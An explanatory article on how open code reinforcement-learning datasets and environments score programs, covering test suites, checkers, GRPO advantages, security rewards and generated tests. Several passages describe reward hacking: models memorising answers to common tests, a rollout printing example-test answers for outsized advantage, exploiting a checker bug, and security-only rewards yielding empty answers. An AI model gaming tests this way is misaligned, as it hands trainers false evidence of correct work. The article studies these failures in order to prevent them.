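# Verification signals in open code reinforcement-learning datasets and environments

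## How a coding task pays its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. When a language model writes programs, the score usually comes from running them. An open training dataset therefore contains programming problems and a way to check the answer to each. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by a large group of universities and companies, lists thirteen such datasets, dated from July 2022 to August 2025. Most of them store input-output tasks, in which the program reads text from standard input and prints an answer, which a script compares with the expected one. Others store unit tests, which call a function and check what it returns. Another family, repository environments, gives the model a real code base to edit in a container and scores the edit by running the project's own tests.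 These include fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the reference change and pass after it.

The checks in these datasets are designed to measure correctness. Whether a model also learns to write secure code depends on whether the checks can distinguish it from insecure code.

### One training step

In each training step, the model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each prompt in a batch. A verifier, here a program that executes the attempt, scores each rollout, and that score is the reward. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely, and the next step uses the updated model.

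Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) published one such loop in *DeepCoder*, along with its data, code and logs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 competitive-programming problems and scored answers to 1,024 of them in each iteration. This required more than 100 sandboxes (isolated environments for untrusted code) running in parallel. In the sandbox, the program reads a test's input from standard input and prints its answer to standard output, with a limit of 6 to 12 seconds per test. Some problems have hundreds of tests, so the team ran at most 15 per problem, choosing those with the longest inputs as the hardest. A wrongly formatted answer scored zero, even if the program in it was correct.

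*RLAX* (2025), which describes a training system for Google's TPU chips, says a good contest problem usually needs 10 to 100 tests and warns that running a smaller sample easily lets wrong programs through. It also explains that the sandbox is needed because generated code can damage the machine that runs it. Both RLAX and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model with a public training recipe, send the code to AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs in the cloud.

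This kind of isolation protects the people doing the training but doesn't affect the score. A program that would be dangerous on a public web server gets the same reward in the sandbox as a careful one if both print the right answer. In a teaching example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward function writes the model's program and a test file into a temporary directory, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise.

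### The functional reward

A reward like that is a functional reward, which depends only on whether the code behaves as the task's tests require. The following invented example is structured like a typical input-output task record.

```
{
  "question": "The first line holds n. The second line holds
               n integers. Print the largest of them.",
  "inputs":  ["3\n4 9 6\n", "1\n5\n", "2\n-3 -8\n", "4\n0 0 0 0\n"],
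  "outputs": ["9\n",        "5\n",    "-3\n",       "0\n"]
}
```

Suppose a rollout's program keeps the largest value so far in a variable that starts at 0. It prints the right answer for the first, second and fourth inputs. For the third, where every number is negative, it prints 0 and fails the test.

This program's reward depends on the formula used. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual ones. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed. The faulty program gets a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 0.75. *RefineRL* (2026), on training for programming contests, uses one of several variants. It counts only the tests passed before the first failure and squares the resulting fraction, which here gives (2/4)² = 0.25.

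On a hard problem, every rollout may fail at least one test, and a binary reward then gives them all zero. A pass-rate reward gives partial credit for the tests each rollout passes. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on three base models, with 16 rollouts per problem and all other settings held constant. The pass-rate reward produced more varied scores but no better models. In one run, 77.5% of the rollout groups with any difference in reward contained three or more distinct values. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a single-attempt accuracy of 40.6% on the test problems with the binary reward and 40.9% with the pass rate. The smaller Qwen3-4B reached 46.4% with the binary reward and 44.2% with the pass rate.

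Their explanation is that the pass rate is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force solution may pass most tests and still need a complete rewrite, while a sound one with a small mistake may fail most of them. Luo and colleagues had avoided partial credit because a model can earn it by printing the answers to public tests. The comparison covers only fairly small models, and larger ones might behave differently. The choice hardly matters for security, though, because both forms of reward are calculated from the same list of passed and failed tests. Two programs with the same test results therefore get the same reward under either form.

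### From scores to updates

The trainer does not use these rewards as they stand. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, it compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same prompt. Older methods such as PPO train a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average instead. The group-relative advantage of rollout i is

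```
A_i = (r_i − mean) / std
```

where r_i is the rollout's reward, and mean and std are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the advantage sets how strongly.

Take eight rollouts of which three pass, under the binary reward. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each passing rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Other splits give other values:

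| Rollouts that pass, of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none fail |

(In the first and last rows the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, and the advantage comes out as 0.)

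In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages the whole program, including lines that no test ran. A careless line in a passing program therefore gets the same advantage as the algorithm that made it pass.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the update for a prompt equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of its passing and failing rollouts. The multiplier is largest when half the rollouts pass, and there is no update when the group is unanimous, meaning that all its rollouts pass or all fail. They put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. *DAPO* (2025) reduces this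 waste by sampling extra prompts and discarding those with unanimous groups. *Olmo 3* also removes groups with identical rewards, and it drops the division by the standard deviation.

The same arithmetic applies to any term added to the reward. Adding a constant to every reward in a group raises the mean by that constant but leaves the standard deviation and each rollout's distance from the mean unchanged, so no advantage changes. A term that is equal for every rollout in a group therefore has no effect on training, whatever its weight. This holds whether or not the shared verdict is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the spread of rewards within the group drives the update, however many of the rollouts were wrong.

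### Adding security to the score

A security reward is a reward term that depends on whether the generated code contains a security weakness. Building one requires a list of weaknesses and a way to detect them.

The standard list of weaknesses is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Each entry describes a type of mistake, such as building an operating-system command out of untrusted text, rather than a flaw in a particular product. According to CWE's *2025 key insights*, the catalogue holds over 900 weaknesses on four levels of abstraction, from broad "pillars" through classes and bases to variants, some of which are specific to one programming language. Version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 (CWE, *News & Events*, 2026).

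To find weaknesses, most designers use a static analyser, a tool that looks for weakness patterns in source code without running it. Bandit is a free one for Python. It turns each file into a syntax tree, runs security plugins over the tree, and reports its findings with severity and confidence levels (Real Python, *Bandit*). GitHub's CodeQL and Amazon's CodeGuru are similar but larger tools. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to write secure code, relied mainly on CodeGuru, which has 131 documented detectors for Python, and counted only findings of medium severity or higher.

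*Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists well-known limits of these tools, including frequent false alarms, trouble with unfamiliar patterns and a heavy dependence on rules that experts write. A clean report means only that no rule matched. Liu and colleagues gathered 91,974 snippets from vulnerability databases, existing datasets and a model that they had asked to write code that broke particular rules, but only 7,288 became certified examples of vulnerable code. Many of the others may have been harmless or lost their weakness when the team translated them into Python, and some may have contained a weakness for which the analyser has no rule.

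The simplest way to use an analyser is a weighted sum. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) set the reward to 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a security score, which is 1 when Bandit finds nothing and lower when it finds something. They trained with PPO, but we can also apply the group formula to their sum, with a binary functional score and the same eight rollouts as before. If Bandit finds nothing in any of the eight, the passing programs get a reward of 1.0 and the failing ones 0.4. The security term doesn't change the advantages, which are again +1.29 and −0.77. It adds the same 0.4 to every reward, and the factor of 0.6 shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally.

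If Bandit flags one of the three passing programs and that program's security score drops to 0, its reward falls to 0.6 and its advantage to +0.10. The advantages of the two clean passing programs rise to +1.68, and those of the failing programs move to −0.69. One finding therefore removes nearly all of the positive advantage the flagged program would have had. This only happens in groups with a finding. If one rollout in a hundred has one, and the rollouts are independent, 92% of groups of eight have none.

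Liu and colleagues observed that models rewarded only for security learn to produce no code, since an empty answer is always secure. They therefore gave the full reward on secure-coding prompts only to answers that contain code and pass the analyser, and 0.8 to refusals, because some of their prompts should be refused. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the analyser with a trained model that judges whether code is vulnerable, and faces the same problem. Writing unit tests for its wide range of prompts would take too many resources, so it compares each program's length and structure with what the code-writing model produced before security training. This is much weaker evidence that the program still works than passing tests would be.

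Suppose two rollouts for the record above both pass all four tests, but one converts each number with Python's `int` and the other passes it to `eval`, which executes whatever text it receives. A functional reward cannot distinguish them because the stored inputs contain only numbers, but a reward term based on Bandit can, because Bandit flags `eval`. Whether the difference could cause harm depends on the program's attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could put data into the program, or get data or an effect out of it. Someone judging a dataset can start with the simpler question of which differences between two programs can change the reward.

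## What the competitive-programming datasets store and compare

Most open input-output tasks began as problems on contest websites. A contestant reads a description of several paragraphs, writes a program and sends it to the site's server, which runs it on tests that the contestant mostly can't see. *Investigating the Energy Consumption of C++ and Java Solutions* (2024) explains that on the practice site CSES, a solution is correct only if it passes every test, usually with at most one second and 512 MB of memory for each. Contest sites built these problems, tests and automatic judges for human programmers before anyone needed them for language models. Dataset builders could collect only what the sites made public, and the resulting gaps still affect the rewards that models get.

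### The collections of 2021 to 2023

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS as a benchmark of 10,000 problems from Codeforces, Kattis, AtCoder, Codewars and similar sites, with 232,421 human solutions and 131,777 tests. It was hard for its time, and the best model tested, GPT-Neo, solved about 1% of the test problems.

APPS uses two problem formats because its source sites ask for answers in different ways. In the standard-input format, a program reads input and produces output. In the call-based format, the problem usually supplies a function header, and the tests check the function's return value. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which presents a later contest dataset, divides problems in the same way. The difference matters most to test writers, because standard input is always a plain string, while a function may take lists, numbers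 or several arguments.

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* scores programs by the share of tests they pass and, more strictly, by whether they pass all of them. People training models with reinforcement learning later used these measures as the pass-rate reward and the binary reward. Neither measure depends on how a program gets its results. The contest sites and the APPS testing framework both let programs import modules and run arbitrary Python.

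The problems are split evenly, with 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The testing problems average 21.2 test cases each, or about 106,000 in total. That leaves some 25,800 for the training problems, or about five each, so models trained on them get weaker checks.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) introduced CodeContests, a dataset for training and evaluating DeepMind's system for programming contests. It has 13,328 training problems, 117 for validation and 165 for testing. DeepMind scraped Codeforces and added two older public collections, Description2Code and CodeNet, to the training set. The Codeforces problems come with a difficulty rating and topic tags. CodeContests also includes correct and incorrect human submissions in C++, Python and Java, and 53% of the Python submissions in the training set are incorrect.

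An average training problem in CodeContests has 2.0 example tests from its description, 14.8 hidden tests that Codeforces shows after the contest, and 79.1 tests that the dataset's team generated by altering existing inputs. The team generated more tests partly because Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters. Long inputs often expose slow programs, so scraping misses some of the most useful tests. The team ran submissions under the original problem's time and memory limits. A later version, CodeContests+, has new tests.

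*TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) merges APPS, CodeContests and Description2Code with newly scraped problems. It has 26,443 problems, of which 25,443 are for training, and about 1.5 million Python solutions. It supports both answer formats. Training problems have 51.6 tests on average, and test problems have 202.3. GPT-4 wrote the inputs for many of these tests.

Only 29.5% of TACO's problems were newly scraped, while 24.3% came from APPS alone, 32.7% from CodeContests alone, and 13.4% from both. TACO contains nearly all of APPS and about nine-tenths of CodeContests, so combining the three collections adds little to TACO by itself.

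Li, Fu and colleagues say TACO differs from earlier datasets mainly in its metadata, such as time and memory limits. They could scrape these limits from CodeChef and Codeforces, but GeeksforGeeks offered only the expected time and space complexity, and they list neither limits nor complexity for HackerRank. They also ran the human solutions to their newly scraped problems against the tests and removed the solutions that failed, including some that the sites had marked as correct. They didn't do this check for the problems from the older datasets.

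### One record, and how to compare two outputs

TACO's official page, BAAI's *TACO Dataset*, documents seventeen fields per problem and includes a sample record. (BAAI is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions behind TACO.) In shortened form the record looks like this:

```
{
  "question":     "You have a deck of $n$ cards, ...",
  "solutions":    [ ... Python programs ... ],
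  "starter_code": "",
  "input_output": {
     "inputs":  ["4\n4\n1 2 3 4\n...", ..., "4\n4\n1 2 3 4\n..."],
     "outputs": ["4 3 2 1\n...",       ..., "\n4 3 2 1\n..."]
  },
  "difficulty":   "EASY",
  "source":       "codeforces",
  "time_limit":   "1 second",
  "memory_limit": "512 megabytes",
  ...
}
```

The other nine fields hold the problem's name, web address and date, the number of pictures in its description, three sets of topic and skill tags, and the expected time and space complexity. For a call-based problem, `input_output` may also contain `fn_name`, the name of the function to call. This record has no `fn_name`, so it is an input-output task.

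The first and last of the four inputs in this sample are identical, but the last expected output begins with an extra blank line. If a verifier compared outputs character by character, no deterministic program could pass both tests. With a binary reward, every rollout would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

A practical comparison rule therefore has to overlook some differences. The rule Li, Choi and colleagues used for CodeContests ignores whitespace and letter case, and treats two decimal numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001. This suits problems such as Codeforces' "Backspace", which accepts "YES", "yes" or "Yes", but would be too lenient for a problem where capitalization matters. When the team checked programs by hand for false positives, however, they found none caused by this leniency.

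Ignoring whitespace and capitals doesn't help when a problem has several correct answers. For example, a task might give n and a target s on the first line and n integers on the second, and require the program to print the positions of two different integers that add up to s.

```
input:            4 10
                  3 7 6 4
expected output:  1 2
```

The first two numbers add up to 10, and so do the last two. Programs that print "3 4" or "2 1" are therefore also correct, but they fail the comparison. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct but only three print "1 2", the rewards are the same as for a group with three correct and five incorrect rollouts. Under GRPO, the three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training discourages five correct programs because they search the list in a different order.

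Contest problems often have several valid outputs. Li, Choi and colleagues estimated how often by comparing the outputs of correct human solutions. They assumed that a problem has several valid outputs if, on any test, the correct solutions gave at least five different outputs, or if two different outputs each came from more than one person. About a quarter of their validation problems met this criterion. They judged programs for these problems against the output that most human solutions gave, and acknowledged that this can underestimate a model's performance. They considered accepting any output that a human solution gave, but this let through significantly more wrong programs.

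Contest sites solve the problem with a checker, also known as a special judge. This is a small program, specific to one problem, that reads the input and the contestant's output and decides whether the output is valid. For the task above it could be:

```
def check(input_text, printed):
    n, s, *a = map(int, input_text.split())
    try:
        i, j = map(int, printed.split())
    except ValueError:
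        return False
    return (1 <= i <= n and 1 <= j <= n and i != j
            and a[i-1] + a[j-1] == s)
```

The checker does not use the expected output. For this input, it accepts "1 2", "2 1", "3 4" and "4 3", and rejects everything else. Checkers for some problems do need the expected output. If the task also said to print −1 when no such pair exists, the checker would need the expected output to confirm that there is no pair before accepting −1.

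A checker can have bugs too. Without the condition that i and j lie between 1 and n, the checker above would accept "0 3", because Python reads position −1 as the last element of a list, and 4 + 6 = 10. A model that found this bug during training would earn a reward for a wrong answer.

None of TACO's seventeen fields holds a checker. Contest sites often keep their checkers private, along with some of their tests. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site with more than 5,000 problems, now offers to license its non-public tests and special-judge checkers for AI training. It has opened a waiting list and says it will publish a full price list at launch.

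Interactive problems are rarer and need more than a checker. Each input depends on what the program has already printed, as in a guessing game, so a fixed list of inputs and outputs can't represent the exchange. Li, Choi and colleagues did not handle these problems separately and noted that this could cause both false positives and false negatives.

### What newer training sets reuse

The older collections now serve mainly as sources for newer datasets. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025) took about 36,000 coding problems from APPS, CodeContests, Codeforces and TACO, most of them available only for Python. Prime Intellect then used a language model to rewrite them for JavaScript, Rust and C++, which brought the total to about 144,000 but added no new algorithmic tasks.

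The verifier for these problems runs unit tests in a container. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) adds a threshold for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. An answer to a coding problem qualified as an example if it passed at least 90% of the tests. A program that fails one test in twenty would therefore qualify, although it would get nothing under a binary reward.

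Other projects have built on these datasets. *Reasoning Distillation and Structural Alignment for Improved Code Generation* (2025) trained on the reference solutions to 15,360 TACO problems, each with a question, code and tests totaling less than 2,000 tokens. A dataset-building script on GitCode, a code-hosting site, loads SYNTHETIC-1's coding problems and requires at least five tests for each. It also shows that SYNTHETIC-1 can store a call-based test as a function name, a list of arguments and the expected return value. Sijwali and Saha (2026) used APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS, for security training.

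Prime Intellect used several smaller models to estimate the difficulty of each reinforcement-learning task in *SYNTHETIC-2*, the successor to SYNTHETIC-1, based on how often they solved it. Trainers can use these estimates to avoid problems that all rollouts would pass or all would fail. Contest problems are still used for training, but they are now one category among many. Harbor's *Datasets*, a registry of tasks for AI agents, includes 15,713 competitive-coding tasks under the name Nemotron Gym, alongside much newer kinds of task such as managing a calendar.

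### DeepCoder's training set and reward

The older datasets need a lot of selection before they can supply a usable reward, as DeepCoder's training set shows. Luo and colleagues first tried APPS, TACO and CodeContests, as well as KodCode and LeetCode. KodCode and LeetCode were too easy for their model. In the other three, they found noisy problems and flawed or missing tests, which often produced misleading rewards and made training unstable.

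Of the final 24,000 problems, around 7,500 came from TACO Verified, a checked subset of TACO, and 16,000 from SYNTHETIC-1. The remaining 600 came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated contest problems, and covered May 2023 to July 2024. All but those 600 came from collections that draw on APPS, CodeContests, TACO or Codeforces.

Each candidate problem had to pass three filters:

1. An official solution, run automatically, had to pass all of the problem's tests.
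2. The problem needed at least five tests.
3. It could not duplicate another problem in the training set. The team also checked for overlap with the later LiveCodeBench problems and the 57 Codeforces contests on which it evaluated the model.

The first filter removes problems whose expected outputs are wrong. It can't reliably detect problems with several valid answers, since the official solution may well print the stored answer. In the invented task above, an official solution that searches from left to right prints "1 2" and passes, so the problem stays in the dataset with its misleading test.

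The team set a minimum of five tests because they found that, with fewer, the model tended to learn to recognise common test cases and print memorised answers. This is reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. It can happen even under a binary reward if there are few enough tests to memorise.

Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, the description published with the finished model, also reports that the developers filtered a subset of the problems by difficulty before training. DAPO discards unanimous groups during training for a similar purpose, but this takes extra computing time because the model has to generate the discarded rollouts first.

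For each remaining problem, the reward is 1 only if the program passes all of the 15 tests with the longest inputs within the time limit.

The limit of 6 to 12 seconds per test is generous compared with the original contests. The card problem in TACO's sample record allows one second, so a program could take six times as long as Codeforces permits and still earn the full reward. Some allowance is reasonable because Python is slower than C++, which many contestants use. The local sandbox follows LiveCodeBench's official evaluation code. EvalScope, another tool that runs this benchmark, also defaults to six seconds per test, according to its *LiveCodeBench* documentation. Luo and colleagues mention no memory limit.

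Choosing the longest inputs favours tests that slow programs fail. It also tends to leave out the example tests, which are usually short and which the model has seen in the problem description. However, it can also exclude other short inputs, which often cover unusual cases. In the earlier task of finding the largest number, the faulty program failed only when all the numbers were negative. If a problem had 15 long inputs that each contained a positive number, a short all-negative test would never run, and the faulty program would get a reward of 1. For Codeforces problems, the longest available input may not be very long, because the site cuts off long tests when it displays them.

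The team decided against partial credit because a model could earn it by printing the answers to public tests, and because the model could end up writing programs that handle only simple edge cases.

GRPO can strongly reinforce a program that prints expected answers without solving the problem, even if it passes few tests. Suppose that two of a problem's 15 tests are the examples from its description, and that one rollout in a group of eight just prints their answers. Its pass-rate reward is 2/15, or 0.133. If the other seven rollouts fail every test, the group's standard deviation is 0.044, and the cheating program's advantage is (0.133 − 0.017) / 0.044 = +2.65. A program that solved the whole problem while the other seven failed would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a small reward and a full one whenever only one rollout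 in the group gets a nonzero reward.

Luo and colleagues did not report an experiment comparing their rule with partial credit, but the later comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues supports Luo's choice of a binary reward. The binary reward still needs tests good enough that a program passing all of them is likely to be correct.

The training run took two and a half weeks on 32 H100 processors. The average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.7. Because the reward was binary, this means the share of rollouts passing all their tests rose from about 60% to 70%. The model's single-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025 rose from 53.0% before this training to 60.6% after it. Problems with known defects can evidently still teach a model to write better contest programs after careful filtering.

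### OpenCodeReasoning stores answers to imitate

*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from the same websites to build a collection of model-written solutions. It merges questions from TACO, APPS, CodeContests and a separate Codeforces collection. Removing exact duplicates left 28,904 questions, only about 2,500 more than TACO has alone. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then wrote Python solutions that include its reasoning. The dataset keeps 736,712 of these solutions, about 25 per question, and more than half are for Codeforces problems.

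The dataset is for supervised training, in which the model learns to predict an existing answer to each question, token by token. The model generates no answers of its own during this training, so there are no rollouts to score and no reward. Tests can be used only beforehand, to decide which answers to keep.

Ahmad and colleagues kept an answer in the final dataset if it contained reasoning and a block of code, the reasoning itself contained no code blocks, and a parser found the code syntactically correct. They did not use tests to select these answers, and many of the programs they kept are wrong.

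They had experimented with a stricter filter on the part of the dataset that comes from CodeContests, which has tests. To save computing time they ran at most 50 tests per problem. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three selections of answers:

| Answers used for training | Number | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy on CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
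| Only those that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Only incorrect ones | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The model trained on incorrect answers scored 5.3 percentage points higher on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on correct answers. On CodeContests the gap was 0.2 points.

DeepSeek-R1 fails more often on hard questions, so the incorrect answers came from harder questions than the correct ones did. The difficulty of the questions, rather than the errors, may therefore explain the result. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a model can learn something useful from a failed attempt at a difficult problem. They did not report a comparison of correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, which would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of errors. They gave variety of questions priority over correctness of answers.

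They also generated 355,792 solutions in C++. Adding these to the Python solutions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 145.5 to 175.5 on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, which require C++. Its Python accuracy on LiveCodeBench hardly changed.

Their 14-billion-parameter model reached 59.4% on LiveCodeBench problems from about the same period as DeepCoder's test, without any reinforcement learning. However, the two approaches have different security risks. Supervised training directly teaches the model any insecure habit in the stored answers, such as calling `eval` on the input. Reinforcement learning with a functional reward leaves such a habit in place if the model already has it and it doesn't cause a test to fail.

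| Dataset | Problems | Answer format | What counts as correct | Time and memory limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS (2021) | 10,000 from contest and practice sites | Printed text or function result | All tests passed, or the share passed | None stored |
| CodeContests (2022) | 13,610, mainly from Codeforces and two older collections | Printed text | All tests passed; whitespace, letter case and tiny numerical differences ignored | Those of the original problem |
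| TACO (2023) | 26,443, about 70% from earlier datasets | Printed text or function result | All tests passed | Stored where the source site gave them |
| SYNTHETIC-1, coding part (2025) | About 144,000, from 36,000 in four languages | Printed text or function result | Unit tests in a container; 90% passed for supervised examples | None announced |
| DeepCoder (2025) | About 24,000 from TACO Verified, SYNTHETIC-1 and LiveCodeBench | Printed text | All of up to 15 tests passed | 6 to 12 seconds per test; no memory limit mentioned |
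| OpenCodeReasoning (2025) | 28,904 questions with 736,712 model-written answers | Python program with reasoning | Valid syntax; no tests required | None, because the programs do not run |

### No field for security

None of these datasets has a field that records a security property, such as a CWE entry, a dangerous function or an input that comes from an attacker. TACO has the most detailed records, but only the tests and the two limits among its seventeen fields can affect a reward. The other fields describe the problem, give its source or help users choose problems by topic and difficulty. CodeContests labels human submissions as correct or incorrect, but a submission with a security weakness counts as correct if its output is right.

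This omission is more noticeable in SYNTHETIC-1's translations, because a C++ program can write past the end of an array, a well-known source of vulnerabilities, and still print the expected answer on every test.

The time limit comes closest to a security check. An attacker can sometimes overload a service with inputs that take very long to process, and a strict limit with long inputs penalises programs vulnerable to this. But the limit is meant to enforce an efficient algorithm, and it can do so only for the inputs in the dataset. DeepCoder's longer limits also weaken the check.

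BAAI's sample code for loading the dataset, given on TACO's page, reads three of the tag fields with `eval`, which is safe only as long as nobody tampers with the tags.

Anyone who wants a security reward on these tasks must compute it from the generated program alone, for example with a static analyser. The dataset has no ground-truth security verdicts to check the analyser's findings against.

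## How model-written tests are made and how often they are wrong

Contest sites rarely publish their full tests. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, found that the human-written tests for most of the problems they collected are proprietary and cannot be scraped. They could still check a program by submitting it to the site, but this is far too slow to provide rewards during training. Dataset builders therefore generate their own tests.

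DeepMind's team made new test inputs for CodeContests by mutating, or altering, existing ones. A mutated input can break the problem's rules. In the task of finding two integers that add up to s, the input "4 10" followed by "3 7 6 4" is valid. If mutation changes s from 10 to 12, no pair adds up to s and the task has no right answer. One correct program may crash on this input and another may print nothing, so some correct programs will fail the test whatever output the dataset stores.

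Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% satisfied the rules of their problem. Mutation also tends to miss the special cases that break a plausible but wrong program. TACO has a language model write the inputs, but a model can't write out a graph with a million vertices, so the tests are small, and slow programs pass them. According to He and colleagues, 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong, and 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests are too slow for the official tests.

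### Two error rates

A test suite's true positive rate is the share of correct programs it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of incorrect programs it rejects. For example, a suite that accepts 90 of 100 correct programs and 20 of 100 incorrect ones has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 80%. Invalid tests and overly strict comparisons lower the true positive rate, while gaps in the tests lower the true negative rate.

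The effect on training also depends on how often the model is right. With the same suite and 1,000 rollouts:

| Rollouts that are correct | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Share of rewards for incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 196 | 92% |

A suite that works well enough on easy problems can therefore give most of its rewards to wrong programs on hard ones. Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, is 82%, 33% and 8% in these three cases. Some papers report it, usually together with recall, which is the same as the true positive rate.

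### CodeContests+: generators and validators

Wang and colleagues replaced all the tests in CodeContests. In their system, a language model writes programs that produce the inputs:

1. A model reads the problem, lists the limits on the input and considers what mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a generator program and about 20 commands for running it, which cover small, large and special cases.
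2. A model also writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys every limit in the problem statement and reports any violation.
3. If an input fails, the error report goes back to the model that wrote the generator, which revises it until all inputs pass.
4. A solution known to be correct runs on each input and supplies the expected output.

The system also writes a checker program for each problem, so that problems with several valid answers no longer depend on one stored output.

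For the task of finding a pair, a generator and validator could look like this:

```
def generate(n, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    a = [rng.randint(1, 10**9) for _ in range(n)]
    i, j = rng.sample(range(n), 2)
    return f"{n} {a[i] + a[j]}\n" + " ".join(map(str, a)) + "\n"
```

def validate(text):
    first, second = text.splitlines()
    n, s = map(int, first.split())
    a = list(map(int, second.split()))
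    if not 2 <= n <= 100000:                 return "n out of range"
    if len(a) != n:                          return "wrong number of integers"
    if any(not 1 <= x <= 10**9 for x in a):  return "integer out of range"
    seen = set()
    for x in a:
        if s - x in seen:                    return "ok"
        seen.add(x)
    return "no pair adds up to s"
```

This generator calculates s from two of the numbers, so a pair always exists. If it chose s at random, most inputs would fail the validator's last check. The generator can produce 100,000 numbers as easily as four, and each new seed gives a new test. The published versions of CodeContests+ cover 11,690 problems, with an average of between 25 and 98 tests per problem. Wang and colleagues removed the other problems in CodeContests because they were interactive, relied on images or had other defects.

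A validator can be wrong too. The system runs each one on the example inputs from the problem statement, which reveals some validators that crash or are too strict, but it cannot automatically detect when a validator has overlooked a limit. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later reported a validator in CodeContests+ that required certain values to be at least 1 although the problem allowed 0. It rejected every test in which one of those values was 0, an edge case that a good suite should include.

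Wang and colleagues measured how often tests reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones by running 1.72 million human submissions, labelled correct or incorrect, on 10,166 problems. The original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions on more than 4,000 problems, mainly because some tests were invalid and the problems lacked checkers. The largest version of CodeContests+ had almost twice as many problems as CodeContests on which the tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. The smallest version had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests, with a quarter as many tests.

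The team then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DAPO on the same problems, using either the old or the new tests. Training with the new tests raised LiveCodeBench accuracy from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These gains are small considering how many problems had been unusable, possibly because DAPO discards groups of sampled programs that all pass or all fail. A problem whose tests reject nearly all correct programs mostly produces such groups, so it wastes computing time but has little influence on the model.

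### HardTests: inputs aimed at wrong programs

He and colleagues built HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 problems from 13 contest sites. For each problem, GPT-4o produces inputs in up to four ways:

- It writes ten small inputs directly, following the examples in the problem statement.
- It writes a program that generates random inputs within the stated limits, which the team runs 20 times.
- If a problem has only a few possible kinds of answer, such as "yes" and "no", it writes a separate generator for each kind instead. Otherwise, nearly all random inputs might have the answer "no", and a program that always prints "no" would pass.
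- It describes flawed programs that someone might plausibly write, then writes generators for inputs on which they would fail or run out of time.

He et al. give an example of why the last method is needed. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program follows each path separately, so its running time depends on the tree's depth. Random trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes the program needs at most a few million steps. It needs about five billion if the nodes form a single chain, which random tests would probably never include.

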